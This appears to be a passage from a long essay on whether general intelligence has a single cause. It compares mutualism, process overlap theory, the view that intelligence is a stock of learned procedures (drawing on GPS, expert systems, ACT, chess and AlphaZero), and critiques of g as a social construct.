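Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the evidence fits a rival theory equally well. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) explains how this happens with factors. A LessWrong commenter discussing *g, a Statistical Myth* thought Dalliard had read Shalizi uharitably, because Shalizi says outright that he does not believe thought really consists of thousands of independent abilities. But the commenter would have found Shalizi more convincing with a credible model of thought that fits the data and contains nothing resembling *g*.

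### Abilities that help each other grow

The theory of mutualism comes closest to meeting this demand. Van der Maas and colleagues introduced it by comparing the mind to a lake. A biologist who surveys many lakes may find that clear water, plentiful plants and a variety of animals tend to go together. Factor analysis would then produce a general factor of lake quality. That factor might have no single cause, because clear water lets plants grow and plants help keep the water clear. Similarly, a child with a good short-term memory may learn better strategies, which let her use her memory more efficiently.

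Their equation for the growth of one ability is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

- xᵢ is the present level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level at which the ability would stop growing if it got no help from others. It differs between people.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. In the basic model it is the same for everyone.

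The first term alone makes an ability grow quickly and then level off. The second term adds the help the ability gets from other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit K plus all the help it receives.

With only two abilities, say vocabulary and reasoning, this means that x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Solving these equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂) ÷ (1 − M²), and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ swapped. If M is 0.25, a person whose limits are both 3 reaches a level of 4 in each ability. Someone whose limit is 6 for vocabulary but still 3 for reasoning reaches 7.2 in vocabulary and 4.8 in reasoning, and her advantage in reasoning over the first person comes entirely from her larger vocabulary.

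Now suppose that the two limits are uncorrelated across people and have the same variance v. Each ability then has a variance of v(1 + M²) ÷ (1 − M²)², and their covariance is 2Mv ÷ (1 − M²)². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

r = 2M ÷ (1 + M²)

If M is 0.25, the correlation is about 0.47, although the limits have nothing to do with each other.

With more abilities, each needs to help the others much less to produce the same correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and set every M, the strength with which one ability helps another, to 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The results were similar when about 5% of the links were negative, meaning that one ability held another back. When abilities helped members of their own group more than outsiders, the simulation produced four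 narrower factors with a general factor above them. This pattern is closer to real test results than the one in Shalizi's simulation.

In this theory, two people can have the same *g* for different reasons. One may have an exceptional memory, another may be good with language, and a third may have no serious weakness.

The theory also suggests why tests given to babies predict adult intelligence so poorly. A 1949 study found almost no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, though by age 11 the correlation is quite high. In the model, an ability's starting level and growth rate do not affect its final level, so early scores are of little use in predicting later ones. Tests for babies may also measure different things from tests for adults. Gignac, a critic of mutualism, objects that *g* is already stable from age three, when the correlations should still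 be weak. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that his main premise is mistaken.

A more basic worry is that the abilities would have to help each other a great deal overall. In the 16-ability simulation each link is weak, but together the links raise the average ability from 3 to 12, four times the level it would reach alone. If every link strength M were above about 0.067, growth would never stop. Van der Maas and colleagues cite later mathematical work in which small random disturbances prevent this runaway growth. But they themselves chose the strength of the links, so the simulation shows only that mutualism could produce a general factor. It also implies that a lasting improvement in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by a sixth as much, which an experiment could in principle check.

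### A shared bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Van der Maas and colleagues classify it as a new version of sampling. In the theory, some processes are general and others serve a particular kind of material, such as words or shapes. The general ones are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and nearly every test requires them. They act as a bottleneck, because being very good with shapes does not make up for losing track of the question.

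Suppose a man has a 90% chance of handling the executive demands of a puzzle and an 80% chance of handling its spatial demands. If he must handle both to solve it, and the two are independent, his chance of solving it is 72%. If his chance of handling the executive demands drops to 50%, his chance of solving the puzzle can't exceed 50%, however good he is with shapes. The same weakness will hold him back on verbal and numerical tests, so his scores on all three kinds of test will tend to be low.

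If process overlap is right, people whose executive processes are strong enough for all the tests should have more uneven scores, because only their special abilities would make a difference. Spearman also believed that abilities become more distinct in people with higher *g*, so this pattern, if real, would not by itself favour process overlap. It would be harder to explain with the simple version of Thomson's model, in which overlap matters just as much when the elements are strong.

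Process overlap theory resembles the core-ability view in that it gives a small set of executive processes a role in almost every task. But a bottleneck in those processes can explain why people differ without explaining how they solve problems. Someone with excellent executive processes who knows no algebra can attend closely to an equation and still be unable to solve it.

A single model can also combine these theories. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues proposed one in which abilities strengthen each other, tests overlap, and some abilities are more central than others. If working memory affects many other abilities, for example, it could correlate almost perfectly with *g* without being its only cause. This is plausible, but a model with so many parts will be harder to test than any one of the theories it combines.

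### Repeated tests

Test scores from a single day cannot show whether the general factor has one cause or many. If every ability helps every other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Testing the same people again can help distinguish the two explanations, because mutualism predicts that a person who is ahead in one ability will improve faster in others.

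Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They report in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) that people with larger vocabularies improved more at matrix reasoning, and that people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow, explained these changes better than either a general factor or Cattell's investment theory. In Cattell's theory, people use fluid ability to acquire crystallised ability but get little help in the other direction.

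Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, this time with three rounds of tests. They also simulated data sets of a similar size and found that if one of the other models had been true, their method would almost certainly have favoured it.

These are the best results so far for mutualism, but neither study was an experiment. A good school or a curious temperament could give a child both a large vocabulary and later gains in reasoning, even if the vocabulary didn't cause the gains. The studies also covered only two abilities. If mutualism explains most of *g*, similar links should connect many other pairs of abilities and be strong enough to account for the correlations among them.

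Research on schooling is open to both readings. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a 2020 review, the evidence is against a direct effect of education on *g* if *g* is a trait that influences many abilities. If *g* instead emerges from abilities that influence each other, one would expect no direct effect, because schools can only teach particular skills and any wider benefit has to spread from those.

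### Brain damage and brain activity

Jensen thought brain damage might be the most serious problem for Thomson's sampling theory. Some patients lose most of one ability but keep another that correlates highly with it in the general population. Suppose an injury destroyed a random half of the elements used by the reasoning test in the earlier example. The vocabulary test would lose 1,568 of its 4,900 elements, or about a third. To leave vocabulary intact, the injury would have to destroy only reasoning elements that the vocabulary test does not use. About half of the reasoning elements fit that description, so this could happen if they were close together in the brain, but the theory gives no reason to expect that.

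Jensen used an analogy to show how a single cause could be compatible with such cases. Two electric motors with no parts in common can run off the same battery. When the battery runs down, both slow at the same rate, but if one motor breaks, the other keeps working. This explains how patients like Hebb's R.M. could be very good at some tests and very bad at others. But the battery only supplies power. If *g* is like the battery, it may be a general condition of the brain, such as how efficiently its cells conduct signals, and the mechanisms that solve problems could still be separate.

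Mutualism also allows abilities to fail separately, because they influenced each other only as they grew. But if the growth equation still applies to adults, the damage should slowly spread. In the two-ability example, if a person permanently lost all vocabulary, their reasoning would decline from 4 to 3. Researchers could look for this decline by testing patients for years after an injury, though they would have to allow for recovery and ordinary ageing.

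Process overlap theory can explain both broad and narrow losses after brain injury, because it predicts that damage to an executive process will lower almost every score and that damage to something more specialised will lower fewer. The neuroscientist John Duncan gave the name "multiple-demand network" to frontal and parietal brain areas that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. This network could support a core ability, but it could equally contain several separate executive processes. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to find out whether damage to different parts of the network causes different problems.

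### Genes and culture

Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a group that is associated with differences in their genes. Shalizi shows that the heritability of *g*, which its defenders often cite, proves little about whether *g* is real. In developed countries, height has a heritability of about 0.8, and the heritability of certain blood fat levels is about 0.5. If you added each person's height to their blood fat level, the total would also be heritable, although it would not correspond to anything real. Likewise, in Thomson's model, *g* is heritable if the independent elements are.

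Asking whether the same genes affect different abilities is more informative. A genetic correlation measures this, and it is 1 when two abilities have the same genetic influences in the same proportions. Dalliard quotes a 2004 review by Plomin and Spinath, who say that genetic correlations between mental abilities are consistently close to 1. This is a problem for the simplest versions of sampling and mutualism. If all the elements or growth limits were independent and equally heritable, the genetic correlation between two tests would be about the same as their ordinary correlation corrected for measurement error, which is around 0.5 in the examples above.

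Supporters of either theory could suppose that the same genes influence many elements or limits. This would concede part of Jensen's case, that different abilities have common genetic causes, but it wouldn't require a single mental mechanism. A gene that affects how nerve cells grow throughout the brain could improve many unrelated mechanisms. Genetic correlations are also hard to estimate precisely, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the difference between 0.8 and 1.

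Jensen's supporters also emphasise that tests with higher loadings on *g* tend to be more heritable. However, Kan and colleagues reported in 2013 that tests that depend heavily on culture are more heritable than those that depend on it less. Van der Maas and colleagues give vocabulary and arithmetic as examples of tests with both high heritability and high loadings. If *g* is a biological capacity, one might instead expect the most heritable tests to be those that depend least on culture, such as puzzles with abstract shapes.

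One explanation is that genes affect what people learn. A boy who is slightly better at basketball than his friends may get more practice and better coaching, which makes him much better. The economist William Dickens and the psychologist James Flynn called this a multiplier effect. Likewise, a girl who learns words a little more easily may read more and so come across more words. Identical twins would tend to make similar choices, so much of the resulting difference would be counted as genetic in a twin study. Kan showed in simulations that a model with mutualism and multiplier effects can produce high heritability and high loadings in the same tests.

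Someone who believes in a single cause can reply that vocabulary may reflect general ability better than half an hour of puzzles does, because people learn words over many years. Under both explanations, small differences in ability can build up over time, but the explanations differ on how much this depends on people's choices and opportunities. The multiplier explanation predicts that vocabulary would become less heritable if all children read the same amount. If vocabulary instead mainly reflects how well people learn from what they read, its heritability should stay about the same or even rise.

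## The view that intelligence is a large stock of learned procedures

Theories of *g* try to explain why people differ, but most of them leave open what people do when they solve a problem. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the common idea that someone who acts intelligently first consults an inner faculty, which considers the relevant truths and then directs the body. He argued that when a clown trips cleverly, the cleverness is in the tripping itself, and there is no hidden performance behind it.

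Ryle's main argument is a regress. Considering what to do is something people can do well or badly. If every intelligent act required an earlier act of considering, that act would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Some intelligent acts must therefore happen without prior deliberation. Ryle called the ability to perform them "knowing how" and contrasted it with "knowing that" something is true. His distinction is close to the one between procedural and declarative knowledge. For example, a boy who has learned chess by watching may play correctly without being able to state any of the rules.

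Ryle distinguished skills from mere habits. In his example, a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark keeps adjusting to what he finds and learns from each slip. But Ryle said little about how anyone does this. His regress argument rules out a faculty that must deliberate before every act, but it leaves open a core ability that works without deliberating.

### The General Problem Solver

Some AI researchers came to a similar view after trying the opposite one. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they hoped would handle a wide range of tasks and also show how people solve problems. Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal and chose an action that would reduce the difference. If something prevented that action, the program made removing the obstacle a new goal.

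The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The biggest difference from the goal is that the large disc is not on C. It cannot move because the other two are on top of it, so the new goal is to move the medium disc to peg B. The small disc is in the way, so it goes to C first, and then the medium disc goes to B. The small disc is now blocking C, so it moves to B, and the large disc can go to C. The same reasoning then takes the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C, solving the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible.

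This method depends on dealing with the large disc first, so it is less general than it looks. A player who begins by putting the small disc on C and refuses to move it again will never finish. Someone had to specify for GPS which differences mattered, in what order to tackle them, and which actions might reduce each one.

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) indicates how much problem-specific material the program needed. Its core, which contained nothing about any particular kind of problem, took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The additions for symbolic logic took up about 2,100 words, and those for a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river took up 900. Only these two sets of additions were complete in this version.

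By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had a later version working on eleven kinds of task, but most of these were still puzzles. Real problems have far more possible actions, and it is often hard to tell whether an action has brought the goal closer. A chess player who gives up a rook to force checkmate seems to be moving away from winning. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* describes Newell's interest in how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them). Researchers came to call methods like means-ends analysis weak methods because they apply almost everywhere but often take too long.

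In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell suggested that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. But the system they proposed needs knowledge of the task to search appropriately.

### Knowledge is power

At Stanford, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started from the knowledge. With two colleagues they built DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. They asked chemists how they solved such problems and put the answers into the program. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, show how each kind of knowledge reduced the number of possible structures for a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N:

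| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb about mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

First principles removed only 16% of the structures remaining at that stage, while the rules for magnetic resonance removed all but one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the magnetic resonance rules also used an additional measurement of the molecule, although the program needed those rules to interpret it.

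Feigenbaum and his followers built programs for medicine, geology and many other fields, work that Feigenbaum (1977) called knowledge engineering in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. The programs reasoned in simple ways, but many performed well. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that about as many again would go much of the way to expertise. They concluded that a system performs well mainly because of what it knows about its field, and called this the knowledge principle. They also thought that little of this knowledge could be generalized across fields without losing most of its power. They suggested that intelligence needs no undiscovered reasoning method, since strategies for reasoning are themselves pieces of knowledge.

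These programs failed badly outside their fields. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. A human engineer who has never seen a particular circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on what she knows about leaks in water pipes, and finally on shaking it. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore thought that a system also needs very broad knowledge and the ability to draw analogies with distant subjects. They suspected that analogy, though it seems like a general ability, would turn out to consist of many specialised methods. In 1984 Lenat had begun Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. He worked on it for most of the rest of his life, and although it found commercial uses, it never became the general reasoner he had hoped for.

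### Skill as a set of rules

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has the most detailed version of this view as a theory of the human mind. In his ACT theory, people store declarative knowledge in small units called chunks, such as the fact that 12 − 7 = 5. They store procedural knowledge as production rules, each of which links a condition to an action. The following rules, written here in the style of the theory, are enough to subtract a three-digit number from a larger one:

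- **Next column:** If the goal is to subtract, then work on the rightmost column that has no answer yet.
- **Write the answer:** If the top digit of the column is at least as large as the bottom digit, then write the difference underneath.
- **Need to borrow:** If the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit, then make it a subgoal to borrow from the next column to the left.
- **Borrow:** If the goal is to borrow from a column whose top digit is not 0, then reduce that digit by 1 and add 10 to the top digit on its right.
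- **Borrow across zero:** If the goal is to borrow from a column whose top digit is 0, then first borrow for that column from the one to its left.

To subtract 157 from 402, a child starts with the ones column. Because 2 is smaller than 7, she needs to borrow from the tens, but the tens digit is 0. She first borrows from the hundreds, which turns the 4 into 3 and the 0 into 10. She then borrows from the tens, which turns the 10 into 9 and the 2 into 12. The columns now give 12 − 7 = 5, 9 − 5 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer is 245.

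A child who has not learned to borrow may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and so answer 355 to 411 − 166 instead of 245. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many children's arithmetic mistakes are consistent because the children are correctly following a faulty procedure. One would expect this if subtraction consists of separate rules, some of which a child may lack or have learned wrongly.

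Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, divides learning into two main stages. A beginner knows the instructions as facts and has to interpret them one by one. With practice, knowledge compilation turns them into rules that she can apply directly. It can also combine rules that regularly follow each other. In subtraction, for example, "need to borrow" and "borrow" could become the single rule "if the top digit is too small and the next one is not 0, take 1 from the next digit and add 10 to this one." With further practice, the rules that work become stronger and faster, and the learner restricts those she has been using in the wrong places.

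Compiled rules also avoid Ryle's regress, because a rule applies as soon as its condition is met and nobody has to consult it first. Ryle still might not have liked the theory much, since he was suspicious of hidden mental mechanisms.

Anderson (1996) claims in *ACT* that intelligence is nothing more than the "simple accrual and tuning of many small units of knowledge". His example is writing a recursive program, one that solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it. Such a program can calculate 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by multiplying 5 by the result for 4, and so on down. Students find writing these programs mysterious, but Anderson and his colleagues simulated how people do it using about 500 rules. They also built computer tutors that taught skills rule by rule, and report that students learned up to three times as fast. As students practised, their errors on individual rules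 fell along a simple curve.

The theory also predicts how long people will spend on each part of a problem. Anderson's group recorded how long college students spent on each symbol of equations such as *x* + 4 + 3 = 13. The first few symbols took about 400 milliseconds each, which the model divides into 300 for reading the symbol and 100 for applying one rule. The second plus sign needs two rules in the model, and students spent about 500 milliseconds on it. The 3 needs two rules and the fact that 4 + 3 = 7, and it took about 550 milliseconds. Students paused for much longer at the final number, where the model applies seven rules to finish the solution.

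The detail is impressive, but Anderson acknowledges that some of his choices in representing the equations were arbitrary. A theory that allows hundreds of rules can be made to fit many results. Even if the rules for recursion are correct, they describe what a student has learned, so they cannot rule out that something more general helped her learn it.

### Chess players and gamblers

William Chase and Herbert Simon published the best-known experiment on expert knowledge in 1973. They showed chess positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The master placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others. His advantage came from recognising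 familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each group as one chunk, rather than from an unusually good memory in general. Simon and a colleague estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

The experiment had only three players, so it could not detect small differences. In 1996 Simon and Fernand Gobet combined results from later experiments and found that stronger players remember even random positions slightly better. They attributed this to the few familiar patterns that turn up by chance. A slightly better memory could also explain this small advantage, but not the much larger one with real positions.

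In a 1986 study, Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker looked for expertise that might not depend on IQ. They studied 30 men who had gone to the racetrack regularly for years, and identified 14 as experts by how well they could predict the final betting odds from the printed racing form. The experts considered as many as seven facts about each horse and adjusted the weight of one according to the others. For example, a slow time counted for less if the horse had been forced to run wide. The experts' average IQ was about 100, nearly the same as the other men's, and some experts with IQs in the 80s reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with much higher IQs.

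The study shows that a man with a low IQ can learn to do something complicated, but it cannot show that IQ makes no difference. With 30 people, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily appear as zero. The men had also chosen to spend years at the track, so people who tried handicapping and found it too hard may have been missing from the sample.

Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with nearly 1,800 chess players in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and several kinds of mental ability, including fluid reasoning. A correlation of that size accounts for about 6% of the variance in skill. Almost all of the difference between strong and weak players is therefore due to things these tests don't measure, and much of it is presumably knowledge of chess. But there is still a small correlation, and a study the size of Ceci and Liker's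 would probably have missed it.

### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar idea to technology and AI. In a 2011 blog post, he argued that we would find it silly to hope for a grand theory of "betterness" that would let us improve everything at once, because things get better in many unrelated ways. He thinks intelligence is likewise an average of how well someone or something performs many mental tasks, and that we should expect progress to come from many separate improvements in what minds and machines know how to do.

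*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from their 2008 online argument about this. Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson argued that if a few general insights were enough for runaway progress, this team should have been far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

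Yudkowsky replied that the growth of human brains had been different because each improvement could help produce the next, while Engelbart's tools did much less to improve people's ability to invent tools. The example is in any case about how a community produces tools, so it shows little about how one mind works. A person could have a very general ability to learn and still need thousands of insights from other people to build a good word processor.

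### Something has to do the learning

The view that intelligence is a stock of learned procedures does not explain how people acquire the procedures or find the right one among tens of thousands when they need it. Someone who believes in a core ability can argue that the ability to do these things is the core ability they mean.

Anderson argues that both jobs are simple. In his theory, people acquire rules mainly by imitating examples, which takes no great leap of insight. Suppose a student sees that 3*x* + 7 = 13 becomes 3*x* = 6. She matches the parts that have stayed the same, looks for a known fact that connects 7, 13 and 6, and finds that 7 + 6 = 13. She can then form a rule for removing a number from one side of an equation.

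To choose among the things it knows, the mind keeps track of how useful each has been and what the present situation suggests. The activation of a chunk, which determines how readily it comes to mind, is:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σ WⱼSⱼᵢ, summed over every item j that the person is attending to

- Aᵢ is the activation of chunk i.
- Bᵢ is its base level, which reflects how often and how recently the person has used it.
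- Wⱼ is the attention given to item j.
- Sⱼᵢ is how strongly item j is associated with chunk i.

When a child sees a 3 and a 4 in an addition problem, both numbers add to the activation of the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. The total activation reflects the logarithm of the odds that the fact will be needed, and it makes sense to add the contributions because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. For example, a study of *New York Times* headlines found that the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing on any given day, but a 75% chance on days when "virus" appeared. The odds rise from about 0.018 to 3, so seeing "virus" multiplies them by about 160. People's memory for words responded to context and the passage of time in much the same additive way.

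People choose between strategies partly by how well each has worked before. Marsha Lovett asked participants to make a stick of a certain length by adding to a shorter stick or cutting pieces from a longer one. They tended to start with whichever stick was closest to the target length, but became more likely to use a strategy that had already worked for them. A model that combined past success with distance from the goal fitted their choices well.

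Anderson borrows Simon's image of an ant crossing a beach. The ant follows simple rules, but its path is complicated because the beach is. Anderson argues that what people know is likewise complicated because the world is.

The account of selection is convincing when the person has met similar situations before. The account of learning doesn't explain how people choose which rule to learn from an example. A student who sees 3*x* + 7 = 13 turn into 3*x* = 6 might notice that 6 is one less than 7, and form the rule that you drop the number and write down one less. The example fits this rule as well as the correct one, which is to subtract 7 from both sides. Students usually avoid the wrong rule, perhaps because they know more about equations, or because they are good at judging which patterns are likely to matter. If the second explanation is right, quite a lot of intelligence is in the learning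 mechanism.

Anderson also concedes something to the core-ability view. He thinks humans differ from other species in how much they know and in the architecture that uses this knowledge, particularly the ability to organise behaviour into complex goals and subgoals. A mechanism that organises goals in every kind of task fits the definition of a core ability fairly well. He and a believer in a core ability would then agree that such a mechanism exists but disagree about how much of intelligence it explains.

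A simple mechanism that everyone has also cannot explain why some people learn faster than others. Faster learners may already know more. A child who hears many stories at home has a head start at reading. Or the mechanism may be the same in everyone but run with different settings. Lovett, Larry Daily and Lynne Reder tried this in 2000 by letting the total amount of attention, the sum of the Ws in the formula, differ between people. They estimated each person's value from one memory task and used it to predict performance on another. The predictions were reasonably good, which suggests that even in Anderson's theory people may differ along at least one general dimension.

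Evidence from chess points in the same direction. Burgoyne and colleagues found that fluid reasoning correlated with skill at about 0.32 among young players but only about 0.11 among adults. The usual explanation is that reasoning matters most while people are learning and that they gradually come to rely more on knowledge, as Cattell would have expected. However, adults who still play in tournaments may be more alike in ability, like Guilford's students, which would also lower the correlation.

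### The bitter lesson

Scott Alexander thinks the history of AI counts against the view that intelligence depends mainly on specialized knowledge. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, he recalls that respectable researchers used to dismiss the idea of general intelligence. They compared it to thinking that a car runs on "horsepower" and that nobody needs to bother with pistons or spark plugs. They expected progress to come from linguists who put their knowledge of grammar into programs and from neuroscientists who designed robot vision. OpenAI instead trained a very large network on a very large amount of text to produce GPT-4. This fit a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had called the bitter lesson, in which general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming methods that build in human understanding. Alexander also quotes a joke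 by the speech recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek that his system improved every time he fired a linguist.

This is a serious problem for Lenat's way of doing AI. He thought people would have to write down up to a few million pieces of common-sense knowledge for a program to use. But the knowledge principle is about what a system needs to know, and a network can get that knowledge without anyone typing it in. Alexander himself counts training data as part of the recipe. A language model trained on much of the internet has absorbed far more facts and worked examples than Cyc ever contained. So Feigenbaum and Lenat were arguably right that knowledge is important, even though they were wrong about how to acquire it.

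AlphaZero makes this reply harder to defend. In 2017 DeepMind gave the program only the rules of chess, with no human games to learn from, and had it play against itself. Within a day it was beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, which relied partly on chess knowledge from human experts. AlphaZero did acquire a great deal of chess knowledge, stored in its network, and its search would have been hopeless without it. But the program produced that knowledge itself, using a method that also mastered Go and shogi.

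Defenders of the learned-procedures view can accept this result, because Anderson never denied that there is a general way of learning. They will find it harder to defend the claim that this way of learning is too simple to count as intelligence. AlphaZero's method is short compared with everything it learned, which favours Anderson. But researchers needed decades to find a method that could learn chess this well from the rules alone, and adding more chess knowledge to the older programs would not have produced it.

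## The view that general intelligence is a social construct

Gardeners call a plant a weed when it grows where they don't want it. Nothing in the biology of a dandelion makes it a weed. Yet the plants that most gardeners pull up tend to grow fast, spread easily and do well in freshly dug soil. People made the category, but it still reflects a real regularity. That regularity has no single cause, since dandelions survive by their deep roots and chickweed by setting seed within weeks.

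Critics who call general intelligence a social construct can mean at least four things. Some mean that psychologists have mistaken a statistical summary for a thing in the head. Some mean that psychologists find a general factor only because of the tests they choose. Others say that schools and eugenicists created the category and built their own values into it. A newer complaint is that the term has no clear meaning for machines. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

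The word "construct" causes some of the confusion. Psychologists use it for any quantity they infer from behaviour and cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or working memory. A psychologist who calls intelligence a construct is therefore not saying that society invented it. Money is a social construct in a much stronger sense, because a banknote would be worth nothing if people stopped accepting it. Scores in vocabulary and arithmetic, by contrast, would presumably still correlate if everyone forgot the word "intelligence".

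### Mistaking a summary for a thing

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the charge of reification famous in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He pointed out that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies were all strongly correlated, because they were all rising. One factor could summarise them very well, but it would be silly to look for the thing it measured.

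Gould also argued that the general factor depends on how a researcher chooses to describe the correlations. Louis Thurstone had shown in the 1930s that several factors of equal standing, such as verbal and spatial ability, could describe the same correlations just as well, much as one can locate a house by how far north and east it is or by its distance along a river and from the bank. But Thurstone's factors turned out to correlate with each other, which weakens Gould's argument because a general factor reappears when researchers analyse the factors themselves.

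Psychologists have sometimes reified intelligence. Akbay recounts in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that David Wechsler, who designed the best-known IQ tests for adults, at first described intelligence as a kind of biological energy. By 1958 he regarded energy as only a metaphor. John Carroll answered Gould's charge by saying that factors merely summarise relations between scores. Yet he also wrote that it is the "underlying ability" that matters for success in business administration, which makes the ability sound like a cause.

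In 1923 Edwin Boring suggested avoiding the problem by defining intelligence as whatever the tests test. When people complained that timed tests were unfair to those who work slowly but surely, he replied that a weak car also gets up the hill in low gear, but later than powerful ones. If the weak car gives a smoother ride, that is a different ability. Boring's definition is safe from Gould's charge, but few psychologists have kept to it. The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin complained in 1974 that testers wanted the safety of this definition while still treating scores as measurements of something real in the mind. Akbay agrees that testers went on treating scores this way.

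*Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* summarises how test scores correlate across a population, and researchers generally accept it. Neurocognitive *g* would be a general mechanism in each person's brain, and many neuroscientists doubt that it exists. Gould's charge is right about anyone who infers neurocognitive *g* from psychometric *g*, but it doesn't undermine psychometric *g* itself, which could have many causes. Serpico and Frixione also warn that engineers who build a single all-purpose mechanism into a machine because people have a *g* factor may be copying something that no human brain contains.

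### Choosing the tests

The social scientist Blair Fix thinks the problem with general intelligence arises before anyone does any statistics. In *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist*, a post on his blog Economics from the Top Down, he asks readers to imagine a friend who boasts of a top score in a test of "general performance". Readers, he suggests, would want to know what the friend had performed. IQ tests leave out athletic, social and artistic skill, and Fix thinks this is only because people ordinarily call mathematicians intelligent and musicians talented.

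He also argues that general intelligence is impossible to measure because the possible tasks are endless. But a test needs only a sample of tasks, just as a teacher can estimate a child's vocabulary from a hundred words. The difficulty is deciding which tasks the sample should represent.

For his main argument, Fix simulated 10,000 people doing up to 10,000 tasks and defined each person's intelligence as their average performance. When performance on different tasks was unrelated, the differences in intelligence almost vanished as he added tasks, because everyone was good at some things and bad at others. He then made each task correlate at 0.99 with the one before it, as arithmetic might with multiplication. The differences still shrank, and Fix concluded that general intelligence is an artefact of measurement even if abilities are strongly correlated.

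The second simulation assumes more than it seems to. If neighbouring tasks correlate at 0.99, tasks that are 100 steps apart correlate at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and tasks 500 steps apart at less than 0.01. Fix has therefore built a world in which most pairs of tasks have nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that every pair of tasks correlates at *r*. The standard deviation of a person's average over *n* tasks, as a fraction of the standard deviation on one task, is then:

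√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

As *n* grows, this approaches √r. If *r* is 0.3, the spread never falls below 55% of its original size, however many tasks there are. In Fix's second world it falls to about 14% after 10,000 tasks.

The size of the spread matters little because psychologists rescale IQ scores to have a standard deviation of 15. It matters more whether different sets of tasks would rank people in the same order. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.3, total scores on two sets of 50 different tasks will correlate at about 0.96. In Fix's model, two such sets from distant parts of the chain would not correlate at all. His argument therefore depends on whether correlations fall to zero as tasks become less alike, which has to be tested on people rather than in a simulation.

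Even quite varied mental tests seem to correlate positively with one another, as every pair did in the Minnesota twin study. *Education without intelligence* (Gatley, 2025) describes a 2006 study that covered a wider range of abilities. Beth Visser and colleagues tested the "multiple intelligences" proposed by the psychologist Howard Gardner, who also thought that psychologists had defined intelligence too narrowly. Linguistic, logical, spatial and personal intelligence were closely related to general intelligence. Bodily and musical intelligence were the exceptions, and Visser and colleagues suggested calling them talents.

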